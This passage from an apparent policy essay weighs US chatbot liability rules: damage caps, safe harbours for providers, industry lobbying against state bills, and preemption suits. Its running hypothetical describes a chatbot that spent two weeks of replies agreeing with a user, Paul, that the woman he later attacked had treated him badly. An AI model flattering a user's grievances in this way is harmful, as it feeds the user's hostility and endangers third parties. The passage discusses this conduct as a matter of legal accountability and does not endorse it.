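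The bill also protects chats from the police much less than its summary suggests. According to the summary, companies could not give police access to chats without the proper warrant. The operative text only stops a government entity from compelling a provider to hand over chats unless it has a wiretap warrant, which is harder to obtain than an ordinary search warrant. A provider could still give police Paul's messages voluntarily. But the clause could obstruct attorneys general, whose suits against OpenAI depend on chat logs, because the bill does not define "government entity" or exempt civil cases.

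### Shields and caps

A law could cap the damages a successful plaintiff can collect. Suppose the cap were $1 million per death. In the earlier example without a cap, hiring 500 extra reviewers would save the provider money if they prevented more than five deaths a year. With the cap, they would have to prevent more than 50. The cap would also reduce the companion app's costs from $5 per user to 50 cents, which might keep it in business without making it any safer.

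Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owners of nuclear reactors must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the policy covers, and in return the law limits their total liability. A similar scheme for chatbots could ensure that people harmed by a small provider's app received some compensation. But unlike nuclear accidents, which are rare disasters, the harms in the chatbot suits happen one at a time, and the larger providers can pay for them.

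Most of the liability protections that American politicians have proposed would not cover Ruth's claim. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers who publish information about their models from suits over errors their AI makes when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use it. The act might protect a provider whose software failed to spot a threat in a therapist's notes, but not the provider in Ruth's case, because Paul was not a professional.

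An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill, and later that Anthropic opposed it. A critical harm must involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The attack in Tumbler Ridge fell well short of that, so the bill would not have protected OpenAI from the suits over it.

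In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalizing AI developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". Paul's attack is that kind of conduct, so such a law could cover it. Much would depend on whether "penalize" means only fines or also the damages a jury awards to someone like Ruth. If it includes damages, the law could end many of the suits over users' violence, although the families could still argue that they were suing over the developer's own conduct.

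An early draft of California's SB 813 included a safe harbour that would have given developers a defence in injury suits if a private body had certified their AI. The law that Newsom signed in September 2026 creates standards for independent auditors, according to Lecher, who mentions no such defence. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots gives a company a defence against certain claims, chiefly that the chatbot practised without a licence, if the company writes a detailed safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. It also restricts advertising in the chats and the sale of what users disclose.

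### What companies have lobbied for

Google has been the most active company at the state level. NPR reports that the technology industry has had heavy input into many chatbot bills, some of which became law in 2026 with wording that exempts most of the leading chatbots. Many of the bills are based on SB 243, which consumer advocates already consider friendly to industry.

In March, Transformer compared six similar bills, in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, an exemption that could cover products from Google and Meta. They also limited who could sue and applied the rules for children only when a company had fairly clear knowledge of a user's age. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The similarity suggests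 coordination but does not prove that Google wrote the exemptions. Google did not answer Transformer's questions about its role.

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and a chatbot built into a search engine or messaging app can add to that income without a subscription. A law that exempted built-in chatbots and covered only stand-alone companion apps would not affect this business but would burden smaller competitors.

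Companies and their allies give public reasons for their positions. The Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, argues that a looser test for a user's age would push companies to collect more data, since they cannot verify a minor's age without invading privacy. Businesses have long opposed giving individuals a right to sue, arguing that it encourages frivolous claims. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a think tank that favours light regulation, also advises against universal age checks and content restrictions, and prefers parental controls and industry self-regulation. The point about age checks is fair, but it does not explain why a chatbot inside a search engine should be exempt from a rule about suicide that applies to the same chatbot on its own website.

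Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) supports a new industry-funded regulator for the most advanced models at the federal level. For chatbots, Google would rely mostly on existing law, amended where necessary, because new regimes would duplicate or conflict with it. The exception is children's safety, where the company supports federal requirements, including a rule that a chatbot must pause and show crisis resources when a user raises self-harm. The paper does not discuss what a chatbot should do when a user threatens somebody else.

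Tech Policy Press criticises Google for arguing that exceptional harms deserve a new institution but familiar ones do not. The criticism is reasonable, because the lawsuits concern the familiar harms. But leaving chatbots to existing law would not obviously benefit Google, since Jonathan Gavalas's father is suing it under that law for negligence and product liability.

Companies have also tried to stop states from making their own rules. Technology lobbyists pressed Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted down 99 to 1 in July 2025, according to The American Prospect (2026). Republicans tried again that December and failed. Supporters argue that following 50 different sets of rules would be expensive and would slow American companies down. The House version of the ten-year ban exempted laws that treat AI like everything else, so ordinary negligence suits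 would probably still have been allowed.

Litigation has been more successful. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that xAI sued in April 2026 to block a Colorado AI law, the Justice Department joined the suit against the state two weeks later, and the court halted enforcement within days of that. Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. The original law concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not chatbots, but a state that passes a strict chatbot law can expect a similar challenge. That challenge would likely rest mainly on the First Amendment, particularly against rules like SB 1119's on flattery, which regulate what a company's chatbot may write.

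### Whether providers should have a safe harbour

A provider that wants to avoid lawsuits over threats of violence currently has reason to report almost everyone, or to stop looking for threats. A safe harbour could remove both incentives by protecting a provider from liability, even if its decision turns out to be wrong, as long as it scans chats, has a trained person read the serious ones, applies a published threshold for reporting and keeps a record of its decision.

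Therapists' experience with clear duty-to-protect statutes supports this. Legal certainty would also help small companies buy insurance. If legislators don't set a rule, judges will. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that the growing number of suits could push Congress to act before court rulings set the standards.

Opponents argue that a company that profits from people's disclosures should pay when it handles them badly. If the provider in Paul's case were liable, it could spread the cost of Ruth's broken arm over millions of users for a tiny fraction of a cent each, whereas under a safe harbour Ruth bears the whole cost. A provider that has met the conditions also has no financial reason to do better, even if its staff discover a cheap improvement soon afterwards. And the legislators who set the conditions would be listening to the same lobbyists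 who helped write the chatbot bills.

Lawsuits also bring out facts that an audit might miss. The public would know much less about the disagreement inside OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge attacker if a filed safety policy had been enough to end the cases at the start. An auditor can check that a company has reviewers and a threshold, but would find it harder to notice that another department has overruled the reviewers, as the plaintiffs allege happened at OpenAI.

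In California, violating a safety statute creates a presumption of carelessness if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Complying with the statute is usually only evidence of care. So violating SB 1119 makes a family's case against a provider easier to prove, but a provider that complies can still lose. As a middle course, a legislature could presume that a compliant provider was careful but let the plaintiff rebut the presumption with evidence, for example that the provider overruled a recommendation to call the police.

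I think the best case for a safe harbour covers only decisions about whether to report a user. Those decisions are hard to make well, and fear of liability can push a company into reporting harmless people. That reasoning does not apply to the chatbot's replies, which the provider tests and can change before anybody is hurt. Under this safe harbour, Ruth would lose her claim that the reviewer should have called the police, if the reviewer had followed the rules. She could still sue over the two weeks of replies that agreed with Paul that she had treated him badly.
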